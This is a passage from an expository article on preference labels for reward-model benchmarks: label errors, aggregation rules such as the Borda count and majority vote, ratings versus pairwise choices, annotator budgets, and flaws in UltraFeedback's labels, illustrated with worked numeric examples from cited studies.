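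Clusters of this kind turn up in benchmarks that developers use. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) ran 114 models on seven benchmarks, including RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. For each item, they estimated how a model's chance of matching the label changes with its general ability. A label is suspect if stronger models match it less often than weaker ones. GPT-5.4 weighed the opinions of several strong models and judged 95% of the 200 most suspect items to be mislabelled. A mistake that strong models share would also look like a label error in this check, but Land and Bikel read flagged items themselves and found some clear errors. In one item, the answer labelled as better claims that women in Japan are expected to take the lead in business meetings, while the rejected answer discusses hierarchy, formal titles and punctuality.

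Many of the errors Land and Bikel found come from mechanical labelling rules, so they fall on particular kinds of item. They can also favour particular models. On the items flagged as mislabelled, one reward model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with the label 78% of the time, against 38% for other reward models. Land and Bikel suggest that its training data may have overlapped with the benchmarks, or that its developers tuned it too closely to them, but they cannot tell which. Either way, if such items made up 3% of a benchmark of pairs, correcting them would lower this model's score by about 2.4 points relative to a typical reward model.

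Correcting labels sometimes changes a ranking only slightly. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), a study of image classifiers, one way of correcting a difficult benchmark's labels raised the score of the best of 103 models from 62.5% to 70.5%. A stricter method raised it by one point and moved models in the top ten by at most two places. However, the correct label is easier to determine for a photograph than for the preference data used to evaluate reward models.

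People can disagree about whether a preference label is wrong. Some RM-Bench pairs match a terse correct answer with a detailed one that contains a planted mistake. Land and Bikel argue that the terseness can be a worse fault than the mistake, but the labels are right under RM-Bench's rule that only content counts.

### Accurate labels for a different target

The two responses in a pair can differ in both helpfulness and truthfulness, and a builder can label the pair by weighting these two differences. Each pair can be plotted as a point, with response A's helpfulness minus response B's on the horizontal axis and the same difference for truthfulness on the vertical axis. If the two differences are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and equal variance, the points scatter evenly in all directions around the origin.

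A choice of weights is then a direction on this map. Due east, or 0°, means that only helpfulness counts; 90° means that only truthfulness counts; and 45° is an equal average. Response A gets the label if the point lies on the side toward which the direction points. A reward model that weighs the same two qualities is a direction too. The model and the labels disagree on the points that fall between their two dividing lines. Those points fill two opposite wedges, each as wide as the angle $\theta$ between the directions, so they make up $2\theta/360$ of the total:

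$$\text{agreement} = 1 - \frac{\theta}{180^\circ}, \qquad \cos\theta = \rho$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the reward model's score differences and the differences that determine the labels. The formula holds whenever the two sets of differences are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, meaning that every weighted sum of them follows a bell curve centered at zero.

Suppose P is at 10° and Q is at 50°. One builder labels at 15°, which gives helpfulness about 3.7 times the weight of truthfulness. Another labels at 45°, which gives the two equal weight.

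| | Labels at 15° (mostly helpfulness) | Labels at 45° (equal average) |
|---|---|---|
| P (10°) | 97.2% | 80.6% |
| Q (50°) | 80.6% | 97.2% |

The order reverses, although neither set of labels contains an error. Annotators could agree with each other perfectly under both protocols, so a high human agreement rate does not rule out a reversal, and hiring more annotators would not prevent one. The models tie when the labels lie at 30°, where helpfulness has about 1.7 times the weight of truthfulness. P ranks first if the builder gives helpfulness more weight than that, and Q ranks first if the builder gives it less.

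In this example, P and Q respond only to the two aspects. Real reward models also react to irrelevant features of the text, which lowers their correlation with any target. Suppose each model's scores have a correlation of 0.8 with its own ideal weighting. The leader under either set of labels then has 79.4% and the loser 72.7%, so the ranking still reverses, with a gap of under 7 points. If P is the better-made model, with a correlation of 0.9 against 0.6 for Q, P leads under both sets of labels, by 85.4% to 66.4% and by 76.4% to 70.4%. A change of target reverses a ranking when the models are similar in quality but weight the aspects differently. A reversal is also less likely when the aspects usually rise and fall together, since any two weightings of them then produce similar labels.

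Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) report a result that resembles the table in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They trained reward models on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, in which annotators judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. On a test set of helpfulness labels, the model trained on helpfulness labels matched 72.6%, while the one trained on harmlessness labels matched 49.5%, no better than chance. They then tested both models on pairs in which one response was safe and the other complied with a jailbreak prompt. The helpfulness model preferred the harmful response 52.4% of the time and the harmlessness model 3.7%. Each model did better than the other on the test that matched its training labels, but the two tests used different prompts, so some of the contrast may come from the prompts rather than the question annotators were asked.

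### The same ratings, combined differently

A builder can change the target without asking annotators anything new. Suppose three annotators rate two responses from 1 to 5.

| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Annotator 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Annotator 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Mean | 3.0 | 3.7 |

Two of the three annotators prefer A, so A wins a majority vote. A also has the higher median rating, 4 against 3. B has the higher mean, because the third annotator's preference is four times as strong as either of the others'. The ratings alone aren't enough to tell whether the third annotator noticed a dangerous error that the other two missed, which would justify using the mean, or simply uses the ends of the scale more freely than other people, in which case the mean gives that one person too much influence.

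Training a reward model also involves an aggregation rule, though an implicit one. Developers usually pool comparisons from many annotators and fit a single Bradley–Terry model to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted scores rank responses by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory. A response's Borda count is the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers it to another response, averaged over the other responses. The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs, and a reward model flexible enough to give every response any score.

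The Borda count, which ranks responses by their average share of votes against the others, can contradict a majority vote. For example, five annotators might compare three responses to the same prompt, with three ranking them A, B, C from best to worst and two ranking them B, C, A. A gets 60% of the votes against B and 60% against C, for an average of 60%. B gets only 40% against A but 100% against C, for an average of 70%. A reward model trained on these comparisons scores B above A. If a benchmark labels the pair A and B by majority vote, it counts this ranking as an error, even though training worked as designed.

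The outcome also depends on which responses the developers chose to compare. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) drop the requirement that all pairs appear equally often. They show that Bradley–Terry training finds the closest fit to annotators' choices, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. If nearly all the comparisons in the example were between A and B, the reward model would put A first. If annotators' choices fit the Bradley–Terry formula, the weighting doesn't affect what training recovers from unlimited data.

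The Borda count can also disagree with the mean. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and whose users mostly come from well-off families. Most users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, but a few badly need the information. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a paragraph about the grant loses one point of value for four users in five and gains ten for the fifth. The average user gains 1.2 points, yet the paragraph loses 80% of comparisons, so the reward model learns to give it a lower score. The two rules do agree if individual opinions are distributed around the average in the same way for every response. Otherwise, Siththaranjan and colleagues show, no method can always recover the average from comparisons alone, because a comparison doesn't record how much the annotator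 cares.

A reward model trained on pooled choices is at a disadvantage on a benchmark whose labels come from mean ratings when a minority of raters has strong views. A reward model trained to predict the ratings themselves would do better on that benchmark, but it might lose its lead if the builder switched to labels based on majority votes.

### How far relabelling can move the gap

Disputed pairs also give a limit that holds whatever the reason for the change. P's lead over Q is the share of pairs on which only P matches the label, minus the share on which only Q does. Reversing the label on an undisputed pair leaves that difference alone. Reversing it on a disputed pair takes a point from one model and gives it to the other, which moves the difference by two. Therefore:

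$$|\text{change in gap}| \le 2 \times (\text{share of pairs both relabelled and disputed})$$

Suppose a new protocol relabels 10% of pairs, and P and Q disagree on 15%. If the two groups of pairs are independent, they overlap on 1.5% of the benchmark, and the gap between P and Q can move by at most 3 points. If P and Q disagree on every relabelled pair, the overlap is 10% and the gap can move by up to 20 points, enough to take P from 5 points ahead to 15 behind. The limit therefore depends on the overlap as well as the relabelling rate. A rate of 10% is realistic, as *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) found that expert and crowd majorities chose opposite winners at close to that rate.

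The gap moves by the full limit only if all the changes favour the same model. With random errors at a rate of $e = 0.2$ and 15% of pairs disputed, 3% of all pairs are both disputed and mislabelled, so the limit is 6 points. But some of those errors favour P and others favour Q, so the expected gap moves by only 2 points. Changing the target from 15° to 45° does reach the limit. It relabels 16.7% of pairs, all of them disputed and all in favour of Q, so the gap moves by 33.3 points.

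The limit also shows how many labels can change without reversing a lead. If P leads by 2 points on a benchmark of 1,000 pairs, it is 20 pairs ahead. Reversing a disputed label in Q's favor narrows the gap by two pairs, so Q overtakes P only after a net gain of more than 10 such labels. Anyone with both models' choices can count the disputed pairs before paying for new annotation and relabel only those. If a protocol drops a disputed pair as a tie instead of reversing its label, the gap changes by only one pair, though each remaining pair then counts for slightly more.

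### More labels per pair, or more pairs

Dorner and Hardt (2024) argue in *Don't Label Twice* that hiring three annotators per pair and taking a majority vote to guard against wrong labels usually wastes money if the aim is to find out which of two models is better. They study binary classifiers, which include reward models that choose between two responses. They prove that, for a large enough budget, one label each on more items gives a better chance of identifying the better classifier than several labels each on fewer items. A numerical search over more than four billion combinations of settings found no exception at smaller budgets.

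If each annotator is right 80% of the time, a majority of three is right 89.6% of the time. A true gap of 5 points between two models then appears as about 4 points with majority labels, compared with 3 points with single labels, so majority voting enlarges the measured gap by a factor of 1.32. Using the same number of labels on three times as many pairs leaves the gap at 3 points but cuts its standard error by a factor of $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.73. Dorner and Hardt show that a majority of three enlarges the gap by a factor of $1 + 2q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the chance that one annotator is right. This factor never exceeds 1.5, so labelling more pairs always gives the more reliable comparison. With a budget of 600 labels and 15% of pairs disputed, the worse model scores higher about 3% of the time on 600 singly labelled pairs and about 7% of the time on 200 triply labelled ones.

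*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) seems to conflict with this advice. It simulated comparisons of two models using five sets of human judgments, on matters such as toxic comments and unsafe chatbot replies. In every dataset, 1,000 annotations or fewer could separate the models on at least one measure, but almost always with more than ten annotators per item. The difference lies mainly in what the builder wants to measure. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) explains that extra items help more in measuring whether a model matches the majority, while extra annotators help more in measuring whether it captures the range of opinion. Pairwise accuracy measures whether a model matches the majority.

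Dorner and Hardt's theorem rests on conditions that preference benchmarks may not meet. The most important is that labels should be at least as accurate where only the better model is right as where only the worse model is right. Let P again be right alone on 10% of pairs and Q on 5%, but suppose annotators are correct on 70% of P's pairs and 95% of Q's. The expected gap is

$$(2 \times 0.70 - 1) \times 10 - (2 \times 0.95 - 1) \times 5 = -0.5 \text{ points}$$

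P is truly 5 points better but appears half a point worse. Adding more pairs with one label each would only increase confidence in the wrong ranking. Taking the majority of three labels raises the two accuracies to 78.4% and 99.3% and puts P ahead by about 0.75 points, so the extra labels are worth buying here. Dorner and Hardt mention that this can happen when the worse model has trained on part of the test set. The reward model that agreed so often with mislabelled items in Land and Bikel's audit may be an example. The theorem's second condition concerns how annotator reliability varies between items. This variation limits how much a majority vote can improve the labels, and the limit must not fall mainly on pairs where the worse model is right, because aggregation would then favour the better model.

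The theorem also assumes that new items cost almost nothing, and Dorner and Hardt list costly items among their exceptions. Preparing a legal question with a rubric, or a pair of long research reports, can cost far more than a label. If preparing a pair costs as much as three labels, the same budget buys either 150 pairs with one label each or 100 pairs with three. Having 50% more pairs reduces the standard error by a factor of only 1.22, so if annotators are right 80% of the time, collecting three labels per pair is now slightly better.

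The assumption that labels are independent is also weak, because most annotators label many items, and one who likes long answers will like them throughout. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) accounted for this in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. In a dataset of social media comments that annotators had labelled in batches of 20, they needed 2,500 annotations instead of 500 to find a significant difference in accuracy between two simulated models. A builder who follows Dorner and Hardt's advice should therefore also spread the single labels over many people.

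Adding annotators does not fix a mismatch between the people a builder hires and the judgments the builder wants. Dorner and Hardt define the correct label as the one that a majority of the whole annotator population would choose, so a typical annotator is right more often than not by definition. A builder who wants physicians' verdicts but hires lay adults has no such guarantee. On a pair where only 40% of lay adults choose what a physician would choose, a majority of three does so 35% of the time, and a larger panel does so even less often. Dorner and Hardt recommend first collecting several labels per item on a small sample, and using the disagreements to adjust the instructions and the annotator pool until the typical label matches the intended task. They advise buying single labels in bulk only after that.

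## Experiments comparing choices with ratings

Changing only the answer format, for instance from a choice between two responses to a separate rating of each, can change the labels that the same responses receive. Psychologists found long before chatbots existed that two ways of asking for the same preference can produce opposite answers.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) showed 173 students pairs of bets with similar average payoffs. In one pair, the safe bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The risky bet offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price they would sell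 each one for. Seventy-three percent of the students asked a higher price for the risky bet in every pair where they had chosen the safe one.

Carelessness doesn't explain this, because careless students should have made the opposite reversal (choosing the risky bet but pricing the safe one higher) about as often. That reversal made up 3% of responses, against 42.5% for the first kind. In a smaller experiment with real payouts, Lichtenstein and Slovic questioned 11 students about their reversals, and two refused to change any answer, even after hearing how someone could exploit the inconsistency to take their winnings. Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people setting a price start from the amount they could win and don't reduce it enough for the odds, whereas people choosing between bets have no such starting point.

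Prices differ from ratings, however, and Lichtenstein and Slovic note that ratings of a bet's attractiveness tend to follow the odds, as choices do. Research on whether people see options together or separately offers a closer parallel to annotation. Hsee, Blount and Loewenstein review many studies in which this difference changed people's preferences. Hsee (1998), for example, found that people who saw only one dinner set judged a set of 24 intact pieces more favourably than one with 31 intact pieces and a few broken ones. People who saw both sets preferred the larger one. Hsee attributes this to people judging a single option by whatever is easy to evaluate alone, such as a broken plate, even if something else matters more. Similarly, an annotator who sees one chatbot answer at a time may immediately notice a violated instruction but overlook a missing fact that a second answer would have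 supplied.

### Ratings and choices for chatbot answers

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) made the first systematic comparison of ratings and choices for language models. They had Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot model, write five answers to each of about 5,200 instructions. GPT-3.5-Turbo rated the answers from 1 to 7 and, separately, compared them in pairs. Crowdworkers did the same for 500 of the pairs, with 13 people giving ratings and a different 13 making choices. Both groups had instructions to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness, along with their own judgment. Bansal and colleagues combined three annotators' responses for each item, then checked whether the higher-rated answer in each pair was also the one chosen.

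| Ratings compared with choices | People (500 pairs) | GPT-3.5-Turbo (42,000 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Same winner | 27.3% | 14.3% |
| Tie in both formats | 13.3% | 27.7% |
| Tie in one format only | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Bansal and colleagues found that choices and ratings disagreed on 59% of pairs judged by people and 58% of pairs judged by GPT-3.5-Turbo. In most of these disagreements, one format gave a tie and the other a winner. Ratings produced more ties because most answers got similar scores, with about 80% rated above 4. The two formats gave opposite winners in 14.2% of the pairs judged by people, or about a third of the pairs where both formats gave a winner.

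If a benchmark builder dropped these ties, the ratings would yield about 295 labelled pairs and the choices about 345. Only about 208 pairs would appear in both benchmarks, and 71 of those would have opposite labels. If two reward models disagreed on 15% of the shared pairs, and the opposite labels were spread evenly across the shared pairs, the gap between the models' scores could change by up to 10 percentage points.

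It is unclear how much of this disagreement comes from the format, because people also disagree when they use the same one. Bansal and colleagues found that a fourth annotator's choice matched the majority choice of the other three 62.7% of the time, counting half a match when only one of the two was a tie. By the same rule, the ratings and choices in the table match 63.1% of the time. The labels in the table each combine three people's answers and should be steadier than one person's choice, so the two figures are not fully comparable, and the format probably has some effect. But much of the 60% disagreement would probably have appeared without any change of format.

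GPT-3.5-Turbo's instructions for choices did not allow a tie. Bansal and colleagues asked it about each pair twice, with the order swapped, and recorded a tie if the verdict changed. The ties in its choices, 47% of all pairs, therefore reflect inconsistent verdicts and are not equivalent to a person's judgment that two answers are equally good.

#### What annotators notice in each format

Bansal and colleagues say that people rate denser answers higher but choose the more accurate answer when comparing two. This would matter for reward models if it held generally, but their evidence is thin. In the first example they discuss, the opposite happened. The instruction asked for a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words, and neither answer followed it. Annotators who compared the answers preferred the longer, denser one, and one annotator called the shorter one "kind of boring". Annotators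 who rated the answers separately gave the dense one 2 and the other 4, mostly because the dense one broke more of the rules. Across the dataset, chosen and rejected answers both averaged 49.5 words, and human ratings did not rise with length.

The example fits Hsee's account better, since a broken rule is easy to spot in a single answer, while dullness becomes noticeable when answers are compared. Bansal and colleagues also tried a third format, in which annotators saw both answers together but still rated each from 1 to 7. The preferences implied by these ratings differed from those implied by separate ratings in 58% of 500 pairs. Seeing the answers together may therefore matter as much as being asked to choose. *How does preference reversal appear and disappear?*, a study of gambles, supports this possibility. People who saw the gambles separately preferred the riskier ones, whether they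 were choosing or setting a price. But Bansal and colleagues did not repeat the separate ratings, so ordinary disagreement might account for much of the 58% as well.

### A winner under one format only

Bansal and colleagues then tested whether the format affects which system looks better. They trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its choices. They used each reward model to select the best of 64 Alpaca-7B answers to each of 553 new prompts (best-of-N sampling). Human evaluators judged the selected answers against those from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

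When evaluators chose between answers, a randomly picked Alpaca answer won 33.9% of the time. Answers picked by a reward model trained on ratings won 39.2% of the time, and answers picked by one trained on choices won 45.1%, a lead of 5.9 points. This lead disappeared when evaluators rated each answer separately, with the ratings-trained model improving on random picking by 5.0 points and the choice-trained model by 4.3.

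This experiment ranked systems by their answers. The systems used the same language model and differed only in the reward model that picked the answers, so the ranking is a downstream test of the reward models. The reward model trained on choices did better under one evaluation format and no better under the other. Bansal and colleagues did not measure the reward models' accuracy on a preference benchmark, so the experiment does not show a ranking reversal on one.

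With 553 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about two points, so the 0.7-point lead under ratings could easily be chance. Bansal and colleagues found a clearer reversal when they used a different architecture for the reward models and had GPT-3.5-Turbo evaluate the answers. The ratings-trained model led 47.7% to 42.0% when GPT-3.5-Turbo rated answers, and the choice-trained model led 47.3% to 43.9% when GPT-3.5-Turbo chose between them. The order still depended on the evaluation format after they converted the ratings into pairs and trained both reward models with the same formula, which rules out the training method as the cause. But GPT-3.5-Turbo had also supplied the training labels, so each reward model may have learned patterns in GPT-3.5-Turbo's judgments in one format and then done well when GPT-3.5-Turbo evaluated answers in that format.

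### The same people in both formats

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, avoided one weakness of that study by giving both tasks to the same annotators, 33 graduate students. The 720 items came from Anthropic's preference data, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness, and each had two responses. In one task, the students rated single responses from 1 to 5. In the other, done at a different time with the items reshuffled, they chose one of the two responses or declared no preference. Two students judged each item, and the instructions left "quality" undefined so that the students could interpret it themselves.

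| Comparison | Same result | Opposite winners |
|---|---|---|
| One student, ratings against choices | 60% | 12% |
| Two students, both using ratings | 54% | 14% |
| Two students, both using choices | 59% | 19% |

In the remaining cases, one of the two judgments was a tie. One person's results in the two formats differed about as often as two people's results in the same format. Dsouza and Kovatchev found no evidence that choices are more reliable than ratings, although developers often collect choices because they expect them to be. Two students making choices gave the same result slightly more often than two students giving ratings, but they also picked opposite winners more often.

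Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the formats may measure different things, partly because the items on which two students strongly disagreed in one format overlapped only about 25% with those on which they disagreed in the other. This is plausible, but students repeating the same task a week later would also have changed some answers. The study included no such repeat, so it cannot separate the effect of the format from ordinary inconsistency.

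Dsouza and Kovatchev also used language models of up to 8 billion parameters as annotators, counting the response that was more predictable to a model as the one it preferred. These labels matched human choices only moderately, but better than they matched human ratings. Chance-corrected agreement was above 0.8 for nearly every pair of models, compared with about 0.4 for pairs of students. A builder who used several such models as annotators might wrongly take their high agreement as a sign that the labels reflect human judgment. When Dsouza and Kovatchev asked the models directly for ratings or choices, the correlation with human labels was only 0.2 to 0.25, and the smallest model showed none. Models with more than 8 billion parameters may do better.

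### Choices added to rated pairs

HelpSteer2 is an NVIDIA dataset of about 10,000 prompts, each with two responses that several annotators rated on a five-point scale. After rating both responses, the annotators said which was better and by how much. They could reject both as invalid but could not declare a tie. *HelpSteer2-Preference* presents these choices and compares them with the ratings.

The difference between the helpfulness ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with the graded choice, compared with 0.55 for Dsouza and Kovatchev's students. The procedure probably explains much of this close agreement. The same person gave both judgments in one task with both responses available, and someone who has just rated one response 4 and the other 2 is unlikely to choose the second. NVIDIA's team also averaged the three most similar annotations for each pair, which removed many individual quirks.

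When two responses had equal helpfulness ratings, the combined choice still favoured one of them 45.5% of the time. NVIDIA's team takes this as evidence that choices capture finer differences than a five-point scale can. That is probably partly true, but the instructions also told annotators to prefer the shorter response if the two were otherwise tied. Some of these choices may therefore reflect that rule, and a reward model that favours short answers would match them.

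Before training, the team removed the 10% of pairs on which even the three most similar annotations were far apart, and the 22% on which the average preference rounded to zero. This left 7,118 pairs and raised the chance-corrected agreement from 0.49 to 0.88. The filters remove disagreement, so some increase was inevitable, but the first filter also seems to have improved the training data. When the team kept the pairs with widely spread annotations, the resulting reward model scored 92.7 on *RewardBench* instead of 93.7.

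To compare the formats as training data, the team trained reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter language model and tested them on *RewardBench*.

| Training labels | *RewardBench* score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Choices, direction only | 91.5 |
| Choices, with stronger preferences counting more | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then choices with strength | 93.7 |
| Ratings first, then pairs derived from ratings | 92.9 |

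The best ratings-trained model and the best choice-trained one differ by 0.3 points, too little to separate them on a benchmark of 2,985 items. The team also used *RewardBench* scores to choose which saved version of each model to report, which makes small differences even less reliable. The last two rows suggest that the choices contain information that the ratings lack, since adding real choices helped and adding pairs derived from ratings did not. The experiment scored all five models against the same *RewardBench* labels, so it does not show whether their order would change if those labels came from another format.

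The same team also trained language models directly on either the choices or pairs derived from the ratings, without a separate reward model. The choice-trained model led by 40.4 to 32.6 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and by 52.8 to 47.7 on Arena Hard. In both tests, a GPT-4 judge compares each answer with one from another model. On MT-Bench, where the judge scores answers out of ten, the choice-trained model scored 8.66 against 8.61. As in the study by Bansal and colleagues, training on choices gave a clear advantage only when the evaluation also used choices. The evidence is weak, because the tests use different prompts and the team selected model versions partly by their MT-Bench scores.

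### Language models as annotators

Some AI judges are more easily swayed by style when they choose between answers than when they rate each one separately. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested four open Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They recorded which of two MT-Bench answers each judge preferred, then told another model to make the losing answer sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering without changing the facts. The rewritten answer reversed the judge's preference in about 35% of cases when the judge chose between answers, but in only about 9% when it rated them separately. The gap was similar for all three styles and held for every judge.

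Some of these changes may not be mistakes, because MT-Bench questions are open-ended and a clearer or more confident answer may deserve to win. Tripathi and colleagues therefore ran a second test with instructions that a program can check, such as "reply in exactly 3 paragraphs". The judges had to consider only whether a response followed the formatting instructions. When both responses followed all of them and one was written in a more assertive, elaborate or flattering style, the correct verdict was a tie. Ratings produced a tie in 85% to 93% of these cases and choices in 2% to 7%, even though the judges were allowed to declare a tie.

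A rating scale that gave every response the same score would also pass this test, so Tripathi and colleagues checked whether judges using ratings could detect real faults. They made one response break one, two or three of the instructions and rewrote it in an assertive tone. The two larger judges stayed about as accurate as before with ratings, but their accuracy fell sharply with choices, especially when the response broke only one or two instructions. Ratings were therefore sensitive enough for this task, though a broken formatting rule is easier to detect in a response seen on its own than a slightly weaker argument is.

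Tripathi and colleagues also made the answers of the three lowest-ranked text generators more assertive and recalculated the ranking. Those generators rose sharply when the judge made choices and much less when it gave ratings. Tripathi and colleagues did not rank reward models, and they left out GPT judges and judges that reason in writing before answering, so the size of the effect may differ for those judges.

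### Which format to use

Rating responses separately tends to hide differences between them, while asking annotators to choose tends to create or exaggerate differences. A benchmark built from ratings loses many close pairs if its builder drops ties. Two good reward models probably disagree most on those pairs, so the benchmark may have trouble telling those models apart. A forced choice keeps the close pairs, but annotators may then decide by length or confident tone. A consistent preference for assertive answers does more harm than random errors because it favours reward models with the same preference.

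The evidence doesn't justify making either format the standard. Separate ratings look safer when an AI judge is checking a definite requirement, given the results of Tripathi and colleagues. When the goal is to choose the best of several good answers, as in best-of-N sampling, a direct comparison is closer to the intended use and can pick up differences that a rating scale misses. It should still allow ties, because otherwise guesses are recorded in the same way as real preferences. For human annotators, neither format has proved clearly more reliable.

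None of these studies measured the accuracy of the same reward models against both ratings and choices on the same pairs. HelpSteer2 would allow such a test, because NVIDIA has released both kinds of label, but the reward models would need to be ones that weren't trained on it. Reversals would probably be rarer than with labels that annotators gave at separate times, because HelpSteer2's ratings and choices agree closely.

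## Overall verdicts compared with averages over several aspects

A builder who labels pairs by averaging aspect scores has to choose the weights, and often weights every aspect equally. Equal weighting is still a value choice, because it makes a point of politeness worth as much as a point of accuracy. The list of aspects is also a choice. For example, a plain average of the five HelpSteer2 attributes would give a response a higher score for being verbose.

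### A false answer with the higher average

Suppose a dog owner asks a chatbot whether dogs can eat grapes. They shouldn't, because grapes can cause kidney failure in dogs. Response A is a friendly, well-organised guide that recommends a small handful as a healthy treat. Response B warns, in two clumsy sentences, that grapes are poisonous to dogs. An annotator who knows the facts rates each response from 1 to 5.

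| | Fluency | Relevance | Detail | Truthfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A (false) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 4.00 |
| Response B (true) | 3 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 3.75 |

Response A has the higher average score across the aspects, but the same annotator would pick B if asked which answer is better overall, because following A's advice could kill the dog.

The builder could give truthfulness more weight. If the other three aspects share the remaining weight equally, B overtakes A once truthfulness counts for about 29% of the total instead of 25%. That is enough for this pair, but a response rated 5 for truthfulness will always beat one rated 1 only if truthfulness has more than half the total weight. A trivial slip that lowers the truthfulness rating by one point, such as a date that is a year out, would then outweigh a one-point lead on every other aspect. People tend to forgive small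 errors and reject dangerous ones, which is hard to reproduce with fixed weights on a five-point scale.

Other aggregation rules handle severe faults better. A builder could compare the lowest rating each response received, which is 1 for A and 2 for B, or disqualify any response rated below 3 for truthfulness. Tan and colleagues' principle that correctness comes before style is similar. These rules also have drawbacks. For example, under the lowest-rating rule, a response rated 2 on everything would tie with B.

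### Several names for one impression

How much each aspect influences an average also depends on how the aspects overlap. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) reports a factor analysis of 12,000 judgments by GPT-4o. This method looks for a few underlying variables behind many ratings. Correctness, completeness and style were closely tied to the same underlying variable, while conciseness was largely separate. When a judge shows this pattern, its ratings for correctness, completeness and style mostly repeat one general impression.

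This can give truthfulness less influence than its weight suggests. Suppose four aspects vary equally, three of them (fluency, relevance and detail) correlate at 0.9 with one another, and truthfulness is unrelated to them. An equal average then correlates at 0.91 with fluency but only 0.33 with truthfulness. By the angle formula, the label goes to the more fluent response in 87% of pairs and to the more truthful one in 61%. If all four aspects were unrelated, both figures would be 67%.

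Ratings of different aspects overlap partly because good writers often get their facts right as well, and partly because of a halo effect, in which a rater's general impression influences every separate rating. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) studied 12 language models that graded 2,377 student essays. When a model gave all its sub-scores in one reply, they reflected a common impression, and asking for each sub-score in a separate request halved the effect. Sunkavalli found no credible evidence that the models had a stronger halo effect than trained human graders.

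*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found that crowdworkers made this kind of error. Some of the responses they rated were ones a model had written for a different prompt. These responses were irrelevant but no less factual, and the crowdworkers were instructed to judge facts in absolute terms. They still marked more factual errors in these responses.

### Factual errors that annotators overlook

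In the grape example, the overall verdict was right because the annotator knew the facts and cared about them. Hosking and colleagues tested how much factual errors affect crowdworkers' ratings of overall quality. One group rated 900 texts, including news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A second group marked whether each text contained any of ten kinds of error. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the overall score.

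Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most. Factual errors and contradictions of the source text had much smaller effects, so Hosking and colleagues concluded that overall scores under-represent them. The true effect of factual errors may be somewhat larger than they estimated, because annotators agreed less about factual errors than about refusals (chance-corrected agreement of 0.64 against 0.94), and unreliable error marks make a regression understate an error's effect.

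Asking about truthfulness separately does not solve the problem if annotators miss the errors. In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues told models to answer either assertively or cautiously, then checked a sample of the answers themselves. Crowdworkers missed factual errors, especially when the answer was assertive. A crowdworker could easily rate the confident guide to feeding grapes 5 for truthfulness, and the guide would then win under either format.

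Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, found a related problem with length in an existing dataset, in which 1,396 people rated 29,347 responses from 21 language models on a 100-point scale. Among responses to the same prompt, one standard deviation of extra length was associated with a rating 5.6 points higher, the strongest association among the 12 text features they measured. Lists and headings were associated with ratings 1.9 points higher.

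The participants also rated their preferred response on seven named attributes. Longer responses received higher ratings for being "factual and informative" and for summarising several viewpoints. For five of the seven attributes, the rating was most closely associated with a text feature that the survey never mentioned, such as length or the language of refusals. An average of ratings like these could therefore reward length twice, once as factuality and once as breadth.

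However, length was only weakly associated with the named attributes. When length increased by one standard deviation, perceived factuality rose by only about 0.09 to 0.16 standard deviations, depending on the method. Longer answers may also be more informative, and nobody checked the facts independently. Participants rated only the response they had preferred, after the conversation, and the models date from late 2023. Chen and colleagues have good evidence that attribute ratings rise with length, but they cannot tell how much of this is rater error.

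### UltraFeedback and its two sets of labels

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) describes a large open training set labelled by GPT-4 instead of people. Four language models from a pool of 17 answered each of the 63,967 prompts, and GPT-4 then judged the responses in two separate steps.

1. It read all four responses to a prompt together and rated each from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Honesty here means admitting uncertainty where appropriate.
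2. It read each response alone, wrote a critique with advice on how to improve it, and gave it an overall score.

A team at Hugging Face used the overall scores to make preference pairs for the chatbot Zephyr. They took the response with the highest overall score as the preferred one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three, according to *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025).

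The data-annotation company Argilla then sorted the preferred responses by score and read some of those at the top. According to its *Model Card for Notus 7B v1*, Argilla found hundreds of responses with a highly negative critique but a very high overall score, usually the maximum of 10. It reported the bug and later narrowed the problem down to about 2,000 examples. While work on a fix continued, Argilla rebuilt the pairs using the mean of the four aspect ratings, which changed the preferred response for about 50% of the prompts.

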